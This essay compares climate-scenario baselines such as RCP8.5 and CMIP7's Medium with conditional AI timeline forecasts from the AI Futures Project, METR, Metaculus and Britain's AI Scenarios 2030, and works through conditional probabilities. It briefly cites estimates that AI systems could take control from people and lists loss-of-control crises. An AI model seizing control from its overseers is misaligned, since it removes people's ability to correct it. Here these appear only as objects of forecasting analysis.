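Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios, because estimating them takes subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. They expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios between them, and they warn that Medium "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". Readers may still treat it as the most likely. The planners of the RCPs had avoided a middle pathway for this reason, but the new set has seven scenarios, one of them called Medium. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is on a trajectory to 2.5–3°C, a range that includes Medium's 2.9°C.

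The new design also addresses part of Mann's complaint. Earlier rounds gave every climate model the same concentrations of carbon dioxide. Most of the new simulations will start from emissions, and the models will calculate the concentrations, so the results will reflect uncertainty about the carbon cycle. Hausfather estimates that warming above 4°C is unlikely by 2100 under the Medium scenario, with a 95th percentile of 3.9°C, but has a one in four chance by 2150.

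### Three explanations for a missed baseline

When Hausfather runs them through the same model, the highest scenarios of the three previous rounds used by the IPCC lead to warming of 4.6, 4.9 and 4.6°C in 2100, and the new top scenario leads to 3.3°C. Scientists and commentators disagree about why the top of the range fell so far after two decades of little change.

Some credit climate action with making RCP8.5 implausible. Chris Smith, who co-wrote the new scenario paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that the pathway was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". When researchers published it in 2011, global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade and coal use by nearly 50 percent, and cleaner alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Andrew King, who also co-wrote the paper, gives the same reason in the subtitle of *Scientists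 have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026), "because action is making a difference".

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, argues that it was implausible from the start. He wrote that it would need five times the world's proven coal reserves, which was "not plausible by any standard", in a passage that a reader quoted beneath Schmidt's 2026 post. Two scientists made a similar case in 2017, calling the pathway's return to coal "exceptionally unlikely".

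Van Vuuren thinks that RCP8.5 was sound but that people mislabelled it. He described it to McSweeney and colleagues as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" that "was always meant like that". On this account RCP8.5 did not fail, because the people who built it had not predicted that it would happen.

Van Vuuren and Smith can both be right, because a future that was unlikely in 2010 can be close to impossible by 2026. But Smith and Pielke disagree about whether a coal boom lasting most of the century was a real possibility in 2010.

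Estimates of fossil fuel reserves give Pielke some support. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite estimates that burning all proven reserves would release 2,866 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that burning proven and probable reserves together would release 8,032 billion. SSP5-8.5 would emit about 7,600 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, or 2.7 times the proven amount, although a little of that comes from cleared land. But proven reserves include only deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, and both would change over a century of rising demand. The reserve estimates therefore don't rule the pathway out, but they show that it needed fossil fuels to become much easier to extract, or energy to become much more expensive, while solar and wind power improved only slowly.

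In High, the world also burns about a third more than the proven reserves, so a strict rule against exceeding them would exclude it too. Pielke accepts this and criticises High for the same return to coal. He also claimed that every scenario in the RCP and SSP sets depended on that assumption. When the reader asked for evidence, he cited a sentence about High and a working paper on the underlying theory, and the reader replied that neither supported the wider claim. Pielke does say that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses.

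Probabilistic studies also find emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's very unlikely. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) uses probabilistic emissions projections from Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington. In these projections, the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed SSP5-8.5's is well below 1 percent. This is a strong reason not to use the scenario as a forecast today, but it doesn't show what was plausible in 2010, because the forecasters already knew about cheap solar power and the Paris Agreement.

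A better test is to ask where a middling world without climate policy would have ended up. The gap between the old top scenario and the current path is progress only to the extent that such a world would have been above the current path. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do. Hausfather estimates that progress on emissions probably accounts for around 0.7°C of this, and the rest reflects a baseline that was never very likely.

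His estimate implies that without the policies, the world would have been heading for about 3.6°C of warming. This is close to the 3.7°C that SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous set, produces in the same climate model. It also fits van Vuuren's earlier finding that most no-policy scenarios ended well below 8.5 watts per square metre. But the split is a judgement, since nobody can observe the world without the policies.

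If Hausfather is about right, climate action explains 0.7°C of the fall in projected warming, which is less than half of it. King and Pielke would then each be partly right, since neither climate action nor bad modelling explains the whole fall. Policy doesn't account for all of the 0.7°C either. *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) notes that government support explains only part of the fall in the cost of clean technology, and that a country can benefit from panels that other countries' policies made cheaper.

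Mislabelling explains why so many people took the 1.7°C gap for a failed prediction. It didn't cause any of the gap, because a scenario's name doesn't change emissions.

### "Good riddance"

On 16 May 2026 President Trump celebrated the end of RCP8.5 on Truth Social. He wrote that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He also accused Democrats of using climate activism to scare Americans and fund "bogus research programs". The New York Post claimed the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and The Australian reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped" their forecasts.

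In their factcheck of 19 May, McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC, which Trump presumably meant, neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had published nothing that called any of them wrong. CMIP belongs to the World Climate Research Programme. The scenario team consulted the IPCC but treated its input like any other review comment. The process was not quiet either, as it had gone through three years of meetings and open review. Associated Press (2026) also concluded that Trump had distorted the science. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is ‘implausible’* (2026) reports that some on the right took the change to mean that global warming is no great threat, while many climate scientists hold a more nuanced view.

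The attack on RCP8.5 started before the new scenarios came out. *Project 2025*, a set of plans for a second Trump term from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called on the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5". In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards that accused the previous government of using the pathway misleadingly. The order also stated that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, which was accurate, since Hausfather and Peters had given that warning. A year later, Trump went beyond this fair complaint about how people presented the scenario and falsely claimed that the scientists who developed it had retracted a prediction.

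Critics of the 2020 commentary had feared this kind of attack. Mann complained that Ted Nordhaus, the founder of the Breakthrough Institute, had already used Hausfather's earlier article in the *Wall Street Journal* to dismiss the need for rapid emission cuts. But keeping quiet about the label would not have prevented the attack, since anyone could look up what RCP8.5 assumed about coal. Trump's claim was believable because the scenario had been mislabelled for years.

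The organisers had barred researchers from publishing analyses of the new scenario data before 1 September, so Hausfather's estimates of how much of the gap was real progress came out more than three months after Trump's post.

### What to measure against instead

Schmidt now suggests replacing the spread of no-policy baselines with scenarios for "current policies", "current aspirations" and "possible backsliding". He thinks no-policy baselines made sense when governments had done nothing about the climate, but governments have since acted, so these baselines no longer describe business as usual. In the new set, Medium represents current policies and High represents backsliding. Low comes closest to current aspirations because its emissions in 2030 roughly match what countries have pledged, though its later cuts go well beyond the pledges.

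Grant and colleagues had made a more detailed case in 2020. They call any scenario used as the central point of comparison a "reference scenario", of which the no-policy baseline is only one kind. Their version of it includes the effects of past policies, such as cheaper solar panels, but assumes no climate policy from the starting year onwards. They thought researchers relied on it far too much. One survey had counted more than 1,200 climate laws and policies worldwide, so a study that measured the cost of cutting emissions from a no-policy baseline was comparing its plan with a world that no longer existed. Such a study would overstate the cost and could make governments less willing to act.

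Such baselines also tended to leave out the damage from warming. In one scenario that Grant and colleagues criticise, the world warms by 5°C with no harm to the economy. Cutting emissions looks very expensive by comparison, because the model includes the cost of the cuts but not the damage they would prevent. The models also underestimated how quickly solar panels and electric cars were getting cheaper, which pushed baseline emissions up further.

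They recommend choosing the reference scenario to suit the decision. Britain has a legal target of net zero by 2050, so its officials need to know how to reach the target, not whether to have one. Officials should therefore compare plans that all reach it, using a central plan as the reference. A current-policy baseline is still useful for showing scale. For example, a £20 billion difference in cost between two plans looks smaller when both need about £200 billion more than current policy provides.

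A government deciding whether to strengthen its Paris Agreement pledge should use the existing pledge as the reference, since that is what it would be changing. Grant and colleagues call this a "current-ambition" scenario. If the country has no long-term goal yet, it can use a current-policy baseline instead.

Measuring what climate policies have achieved so far still requires a no-policy baseline. The UN Environment Programme used one to estimate that policies in force in 2019 would cut emissions in 2030 by only about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Grant and colleagues also accept a no-policy baseline where it is uncertain whether existing policies will last. The new CMIP7 set has no such baseline, so measuring the total effect of climate policy will require one from elsewhere, as when Hausfather went back to SSP5-8.5 for his 0.7°C estimate.

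Governments should be wary of setting targets against a no-policy baseline. Some countries have promised to cut emissions by a given percentage below a projection of what they would otherwise be, and some of these countries have indicated that they might revise the projection. Suppose a country promises a 20 percent cut from a projected 500 million tonnes, which allows it 400 million. If it later raises the projection to 600 million, it can emit 480 million and still keep its promise.

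Grant and colleagues also wanted researchers to stop using "business as usual" as a scenario label. They argued that climate policy or climate damage will disrupt any possible future, so no scenario can accurately be called usual. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention the phrase in describing the High scenario, but only to reject it.

A current-policy baseline goes out of date whenever a government changes its policies. Schmidt thinks the real problem with the scenarios is that they seem to take a decade to update, while banks and consultants use them as predictions. He believes they could be updated yearly if funders made this a priority. Otherwise, researchers in the mid-2030s may still be measuring new climate laws against the policies of 2025.

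## Forecasts that assume nothing slows AI down

The designers of the new climate scenarios state which policies each one includes. AI forecasters often publish only a date, such as the year in which AI systems will be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. That date may be a conditional forecast that assumes AI advances at the technically feasible pace, even though it looks like a prediction of when the event will happen. Readers can't tell which it is from the date alone. Until August 2026, one of the best-known forecasting groups had not decided which kind of forecast it was publishing.

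### A model without governments

The AI Futures Project became widely known for a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) stated that their goal was predictive accuracy, and readers could easily take the title for their expected date. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

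The group printed the conditions for some of its forecasts next to the dates. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement about the speed of progress after AI masters programming, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training does not increase. The first condition sets an early start but the second slows progress, so conditions don't always make a forecast more dramatic.

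In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its older methods with a single mathematical model, announced in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model is meant to predict when AI systems will reach key milestones. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

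A simplified version that the group published in August 2026 shows how such a date comes about. It relies on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. The time until the milestone is then

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

where *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and 5 months for *d*. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derive from surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, it arrives in November 2027.

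No term in the formula represents a law, a lawsuit, an accident or a company's decision to wait. The full model adds growth in computing power and the speed-up from automating AI research, but these are also technical and economic inputs. Someone can use the model to forecast a date without considering politics, and readers can't tell from the date alone whether they did.

The measured doubling time already includes any delays that companies and regulators have caused so far, and extrapolating the trend continues them. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, similarly argues that problems with AI systems' reasoning and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) have held uplift down, so the trend should already reflect them. A trend line therefore assumes that nothing new slows AI, and in that respect it is closer to a current-policy baseline than to the fastest pace the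 technology would allow.

### The clarification of August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (16 August 2026) wrote in an appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been very clear whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually appear in the world or assuming that development went as fast as was technically feasible, for example without government intervention. Their supplementary materials had implied that they adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They made all their forecasts from then on "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible" and edited the supplementary materials to match.

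Before this, two careful readers could have adjusted Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 in opposite directions. One, having read the supplementary materials, might have assumed that the date already allowed for regulation and concluded that the technology itself could be ready sooner. The other might have assumed that the date left regulation out and added a year or two. The appendix doesn't identify which forecaster had assumed what, so nobody can now convert the older dates reliably. The same post charts the group's forecasts of human-level AI back to 2021, and those charts may connect dates that rested on different assumptions.

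Lifland and colleagues forecast the feasible pace because they think it is more informative than an estimate that tries to allow for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. In the same update, they rebuilt the model to simulate the training of the leading AI system explicitly. They say one benefit is that the model can now predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. This suggests they might use the feasible pace as the baseline for such estimates, much as CBO uses current law.

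The choice also suits the forecasters' evidence. Surveys of programmers, company revenue and benchmark scores can support a claim about how fast AI could improve, but they are little help in predicting what a legislature will do. Forecasters with no special knowledge of politics may reasonably leave that prediction to someone else.

But many people who look up these dates want to know what will happen. A ministry planning how many software engineers to train, or a student deciding whether to become one, needs a date that allows for slowdowns. The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If governments halt large training runs in 2027, nobody will find out whether the feasible-pace date was right.

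The update's "technically feasible" pace assumes that computing power grows in line with forecast investment, not unlimited spending, so a wartime-style government programme could in principle beat it. Halstead notes that the group had not updated those figures since December 2025, although he had come to expect more spending.

The other term is "all-things-considered", which the forecasters use for their personal estimates after adjusting the model's output. Eli Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thinks the model is too confident, so he lowers the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent. Kokotajlo moves his date one month earlier. The adjustments they list are all for ways the model might be wrong about the technology, and none is for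 regulation, backlash or restraint, so these are conditional forecasts despite the label.

### The November update and its title

The group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came less than three months later, after a report on Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November.

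They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

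The new dates came from several extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. The earliest median, February 2027, came from the August model after the forecasters discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. That method uses the evidence properly, but it relies on futures that had very low probability in the model three months before, and Lifland and colleagues were still trying to work out why the model had been wrong.

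They state the condition in the main forecast itself, writing that the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This improves on the earlier vagueness, and the condition is less sweeping than the one in August. A war that cut off the supply of chips would not be a deliberate slowdown, and a two-week pause at one company might not be a substantial one, yet either would keep development below the technically feasible pace. Read literally, the November forecast should allow for such events. But the extrapolations account for neither wars nor laws that slow AI, so the two conditions probably describe the same calculation.

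The condition appears in brackets after one sentence. The next sentence, which gives the 35 to 65 percent, doesn't repeat the condition, though it presumably still applies. The post's full title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, predicts an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, without stating the condition.

Summaries of the update often left out the condition, and the forecasters were among the first to drop it. *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's blog post surveying the reactions, quotes Kokotajlo's announcement that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all" and Lifland's statement that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Neither statement includes the condition, though the post also quotes the passage from the update that does. In an earlier post, *AI #194*, thezvi had written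 that Kokotajlo "now has a baseline scenario of the intelligence explosion happening in 2027". Here "baseline" means the path someone expects, but Kokotajlo's forecast was closer to a benchmark for measuring the effect of a pause.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli shortened the claim further in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He reports the 35 to 65 percent accurately but then writes, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." This presents roughly even odds as a prediction. It also uses "superintelligence" for AI that matches or exceeds the top human experts, though the word usually means AI much better than they are. Leaving out the condition that nothing slows AI down hardly affects his own argument, which would be a reason to doubt the forecast even if the condition held. He objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that progress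 in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly.

The assumption that nothing slows AI down matters more when comparing forecasts. thezvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. He also notes that timelines would lengthen if AI companies or governments agreed to limit the pace. It is unclear from his figure alone whether it includes some chance of such an agreement. If it does, he and the AI Futures Project may disagree about technology less than it seems, or not at all. If it doesn't, they disagree about how fast AI can improve.

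### Questions that carry a condition

The wording of a survey question can make a forecast conditional. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will outperform people at every task, and asks them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Their answers depend on that assumption, even when a headline reports the median year without it.

It is less clear what the condition excludes. A world war or a collapse in research funding would surely count as a major disruption. A law requiring licences for the largest training runs would leave most of science untouched, and some respondents might think it a good thing and so not "negative" either. A company that held back a finished system for safety reasons would not disrupt science. One respondent may therefore include likely regulation in her date while another ignores it, and the median combines the two.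 The AI Futures Project's few authors had the same confusion, but they could resolve it by talking to each other.

The best-known questions about general AI on Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, ask when a developer will publicly announce a system that meets a list of criteria. They don't assume that AI will avoid regulation or a pause, so a delay from any cause makes the correct answer later. Forecasters who want a good score have to allow for all such delays, so their answers should in principle be all-things-considered forecasts. But some may extrapolate technical trends and ignore politics, which would make the site's median partly a feasible-pace forecast.

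Comparing a survey median with a Metaculus median therefore mixes a conditional forecast with an unconditional one. If the same people answered both questions about the same milestone, their survey date should be no later than their Metaculus date, because the survey's condition can only remove delays. If the survey date is later, the respondents or the definitions of the milestone must differ.

A forecasting question can also be built around a condition. In August 2025, METR (2025) described a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. One question asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The answers make sense only with that condition. But the condition is about what AI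 can do, and it doesn't exclude a government response. A respondent who expected regulators to react to such a system should have given a lower probability of the acceleration. The answers are conditional on AI reaching that capability, but all-things-considered about what happens next. The sample was too small to represent experts in general.

### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

A reader with a conditional forecast can work out an overall probability by adding the missing possibilities. First, list the slowdowns that might happen, including "none", so that exactly one item on the list will turn out to be true. Then multiply the probability of each by the chance that the milestone still arrives in time, and add up the results:

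P(*M*) = P(*S*₀) × P(*M* | *S*₀) + P(*S*₁) × P(*M* | *S*₁) + P(*S*₂) × P(*M* | *S*₂) + …

*M* is the milestone arriving by a given date, *S*₀ is no slowdown, and *S*₁, *S*₂, … are the different slowdowns. The vertical bar means "given". A conditional forecast such as the November one gives only P(*M* | *S*₀), so readers have to estimate the other terms themselves.

Suppose someone takes "likely" in the November update to mean a 60 percent chance if there is no substantial slowdown. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance of no substantial slowdown, a 20 percent chance of a moderate one that would cut the milestone's probability to 30 percent, and a 10 percent chance of a ban that would rule the milestone out for 2027. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0, or 48 percent. She therefore thinks the milestone is slightly unlikely, even though she accepts everything the forecasters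 claimed about the technology.

Even this sum is wrong if governments tend to step in when AI is moving fast. The formula requires the chance of the milestone in futures where no slowdown happens to occur, but a model without governments gives the chance if nobody could slow AI down in any future. The two can differ greatly.

### Ruling a slowdown out and seeing none

In a simple case, fast and slow technical progress are equally likely. Governments step in with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. If they step in, advanced AI does not arrive by 2030. If they don't, it arrives by 2030 with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. The table shows outcomes for 1,000 possible futures.

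| | Fast progress | Slow progress | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Governments step in | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Governments do not step in | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| AI arrives by 2030 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| AI would arrive by 2030 if governments never stepped in | 400 | 50 | 450 |

If the forecaster assumes that no one intervenes, development proceeds as fast as the technology allows in all 1,000 futures, and advanced AI arrives in 450 of them, a probability of 45 percent.

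Among the 500 futures in which governments happen not to step in, AI arrives in 120, a probability of 24 percent. It is lower because governments mostly leave AI alone when progress is slow. The absence of intervention is therefore evidence of slow progress, and 400 of these 500 futures are slow ones.

The all-things-considered forecast counts all 1,000 futures. AI arrives in 120 of them, or 12 percent. The formula gives the same answer: 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.12. Using the 45 percent in place of the 24 percent would give 22.5 percent, nearly double the correct figure.

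Statisticians call the 24 percent the result of conditioning on an event and the 45 percent the result of intervening, which means setting the event to occur in every possible future. They sometimes write the second as P(*M* | do(no government action)) to distinguish it from an ordinary conditional probability. In everyday writing, "conditional" can mean either. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate technical trends and, so far as their method shows, do not treat government inaction as a sign of slow progress. Their forecasts therefore correspond to the 45 percent, even though the August wording, "conditional on" going as fast as feasible, sounds like the 24 percent.

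The right number depends on its use. An official deciding whether to intervene needs the 45 percent figure, because she wants to know what will happen if she does nothing. The fair price of a bet on AI arriving by 2030, with stakes returned if governments intervene, is 24 percent, so an official who relied on that price would underestimate the danger. A pension fund that has to prepare for whatever actually happens needs the 12 percent figure.

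The gap between 45 and 24 percent exists only because governments in the example are more likely to step in when progress is fast. If they stepped in half the time whatever the pace, the first two answers would both be 45 percent and the overall forecast 22.5 percent. The gap can also go the other way, because investors, unlike governments, are more likely to pull back when progress disappoints. If the slowdown in the example were a funding collapse, with probability 0.2 when progress is fast and 0.8 when it is slow, progress would be fast in most of the futures without a collapse. AI would arrive by 2030 in 66 percent of those futures, compared with 45 percent if collapses were impossible. A forecaster who groups regulation and funding together as "slowdowns" may not know whether her estimate is too high or too low.

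Some people estimate AI risk both with and without a policy response, so listeners can tell which claim assumes that nobody reacts. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the published version of three lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives two estimates of the risk that AI systems take control from people. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance would be something like a coin flip. With realistic policy responses he still considers it exceptionally high, though the introduction gives no number for that case.

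The distinction also affects how much a forecast should change in response to news such as METR's report. If new evidence in the example made it certain that progress is fast, the forecast that rules out intervention would rise from 45 to 80 percent. The all-things-considered forecast would rise only from 12 to 16 percent, because governments in the example step in four times out of five when progress is fast. Real governments may be much less responsive. If they stepped in half the time regardless of speed, the same news would raise the all-things-considered forecast from 22.5 to 40 percent. METR's measurements of Anthropic can support the rise in the no-intervention forecast, but how much the all-things-considered forecast should rise depends on evidence about governments.

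## AI scenarios that leave policy out on purpose

AI 2027's forecasters decided only in August 2026 that their dates left out slowdowns by governments. Other writers decide this at the start and tell the reader, which is better practice. But later in the document, or in someone else's summary, "this would happen if nobody acted" can still become "this will happen".

### Britain's scenarios for 2030

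*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five scenarios for AI in 2030 that British officials can use to test their plans. The office built them from six "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, how widely access to it spreads, how secure it is, how much people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far states cooperate. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

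The office used much the same method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. It combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways, removed the incoherent combinations and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. The experts picked the five they found most diverse and informative, which need not be the most likely. The 2026 report doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are either.

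The scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can use them to test such interventions. If a scenario already had Britain retraining laid-off office workers, an official who tested a retraining programme against it would see little effect. Other governments do act, and their actions differ between scenarios. In the table, a cooperation score of 1 means rivalry and conflict over AI, and 5 means shared standards for governing it.

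| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Cooperation between states | What other governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | 3 | Use trade controls more to limit access to AI inputs |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | 2 | Impose export controls as the world splits into American and Chinese spheres |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | 5 | Agree on safety standards among allies, with partial compliance |
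| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | 1 | The US steers its leading AI companies without owning them |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 1 | The US forms a partnership with its leading companies, and China nationalises its AI sector |

A passage on the scenarios' limitations excludes "government interventions" in general, but the table shows that the office didn't apply this wider rule. The narrower rule, which excludes only UK interventions, also has gaps. In Augmented Growth, the allies that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so the scenario already includes a British policy. An official deciding whether Britain should sign such standards can't use Augmented Growth as a baseline.

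In Transformation Economy, the British government takes no new action on AI even though unemployment reaches recession levels, large crowds protest against AI, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. Existing policies seem to continue, since planning constraints still limit computing capacity and welfare spending rises as people lose their jobs. For Britain, the scenario is therefore close to a current-policy baseline. It is useful to an official who wants to test a response, but it would be hard to believe as a prediction of how a government facing those voters would behave.

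The office repeatedly states that its scenarios are not predictions, yet some of its key findings read like predictions. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, although many companies and countries compete at the frontier in its Open Frontier scenario. The five scenarios have no probabilities attached, so that expectation has to rest on the office's research and consultation with experts instead.

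Another finding is that AI could cause serious, "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". But the office describes an existential threat in Take-Off, where governments intervene a great deal. The US government controls access to the leading systems, and its arms race with China is one reason people dismiss safety warnings. Take-Off lacks intervention that puts safety first, and Britain, which has lost much of its global influence, could hardly provide that alone. The finding is plausible, but the scenarios don't compare the same world with and without government action on safety.

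In its outlooks to 2040 for the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, the office writes that "without intervention, unemployment will continue to rise". This forecast assumes both that the scenario occurs and that there is no policy response. A newspaper that quoted only that sentence could easily present it as an official forecast of mass unemployment.

In a case study in the report, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It treated high AI capability as given and used only the three more advanced scenarios, which removed part of the uncertainty. Choosing demanding cases is sensible for a stress test, but the department explained its choice by saying that the strategic question is how Britain uses and governs advanced AI, not whether it will exist. That is a forecast that advanced AI will exist, and the scenarios contain no probabilities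 to support it.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, kept closer to the original purpose. They collected possible AI crises of four kinds, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system, and checked which of the five British scenarios each crisis could occur in. Every crisis fitted at least two. They concluded, without needing probabilities, that the government can't dismiss these crises as outside the uncertainty it has itself declared. They also acknowledged that most of their crises suit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, probably partly because they chose the most severe crisis whenever several fitted the same slot.

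### Whose choice a baseline leaves out

The British scenarios illustrate the principle that a baseline used to make a decision should leave out the decision-maker's own choice but include everyone else's. An official deciding whether her government should act needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, and other governments will still act in that case.

In the earlier example of 1,000 possible futures, advanced AI arrived by 2030 in 450 of them if no government could step in. If another government would stop AI in half of those 450 futures whatever the official's own government does, her baseline is 225 futures, or 22.5 percent. Her government can't prevent more arrivals than that, so starting from 45 percent would double her estimate of the most her policy could achieve.

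The principle works well for a single state, as long as the state's own choices are carefully defined. The Government Office for Science offers its scenarios as a shared baseline for all departments, so two departments may each test a policy against a Britain in which neither acts. If each finds that its scheme would keep the same 50,000 people in work, adding the results counts those people twice.

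Governments may also act later if they don't act now. Suppose Parliament would pass an AI law in 2029 after an accident. Passing the same law in 2027 would add two years of protection, but compared with a baseline that has no British AI law at all, it would also appear to add the protection in every year after 2029. A minister can still use a baseline that leaves out future legislation, as CBO does, provided she doesn't treat the result as an estimate of what her law will add.

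A company's no-intervention baseline leaves out the company's own restraint. Suppose three companies are on course to build a dangerous system, the leader in 2029 and the other two in 2030, and each considers a two-year pause. If only the leader pauses, the first dangerous system arrives in 2030, a delay of one year. If only one of the others pauses, it still arrives in 2029. If all three pause, it arrives in 2031, a delay of two years. Each company can correctly calculate the effect of pausing alone, but those effects add up to one year, half the delay they could achieve together.

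The baseline specifies what the rivals do if the leading company carries on, but not what they do if it stops. If its pause led the other two to pause as well, its decision would gain the full two years. A company that says its restraint would be pointless because others are racing is assuming that they would race whatever it did.

If the decision-maker is all governments together, the baseline leaves out all public policy on AI. It still includes companies, customers, accidents, and protests that never lead to a law. Comparing scenarios with this baseline shows what governments could achieve jointly, but it is a poor guide for any one government, since none controls what the others do.

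Scenarios without policy also tend to leave out only the policies that restrain AI. Governments speed AI up too, through subsidies, military orders and races such as the one in Take-Off, and a baseline without any policy should exclude these as well. A scenario in which governments race but never restrain anyone is a baseline only for the choice of whether to restrain AI development.

### Plan A and the year 2030

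The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, starts from an unrestrained AI race. The group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group writes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

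Under the plan, the two countries control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep improving their systems until the mid-2030s and then pause at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers use those systems to work on alignment before anyone builds something smarter.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have an incentive to. The British office left its own government's choice blank for officials to fill in, whereas the AI Futures Project wrote in the best American choice it could devise. In both cases, foreign governments do what the writers think they plausibly would.

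The plan's ten-year delay depends on the date of 2030, which assumes no decisive action by Washington or Beijing. Yet the group doesn't expect American politics to stay quiet. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises its prediction that AI will dominate the 2028 presidential election, that candidates will compete with bold proposals, and that one of these will take effect in 2029. If so, rejecting Plan A would not leave America with no policy. It would probably get one of the other four plans that the group describes:

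- **Plan B:** America tries to sabotage rival AI projects, mainly China's, to buy time.
- **Plan C:** America uses up its lead over China, roughly as in AI 2027 but with more awareness of the danger.
- **Plan D:** Everyone races to superintelligence. thezvi thinks the world is mostly still on this path.
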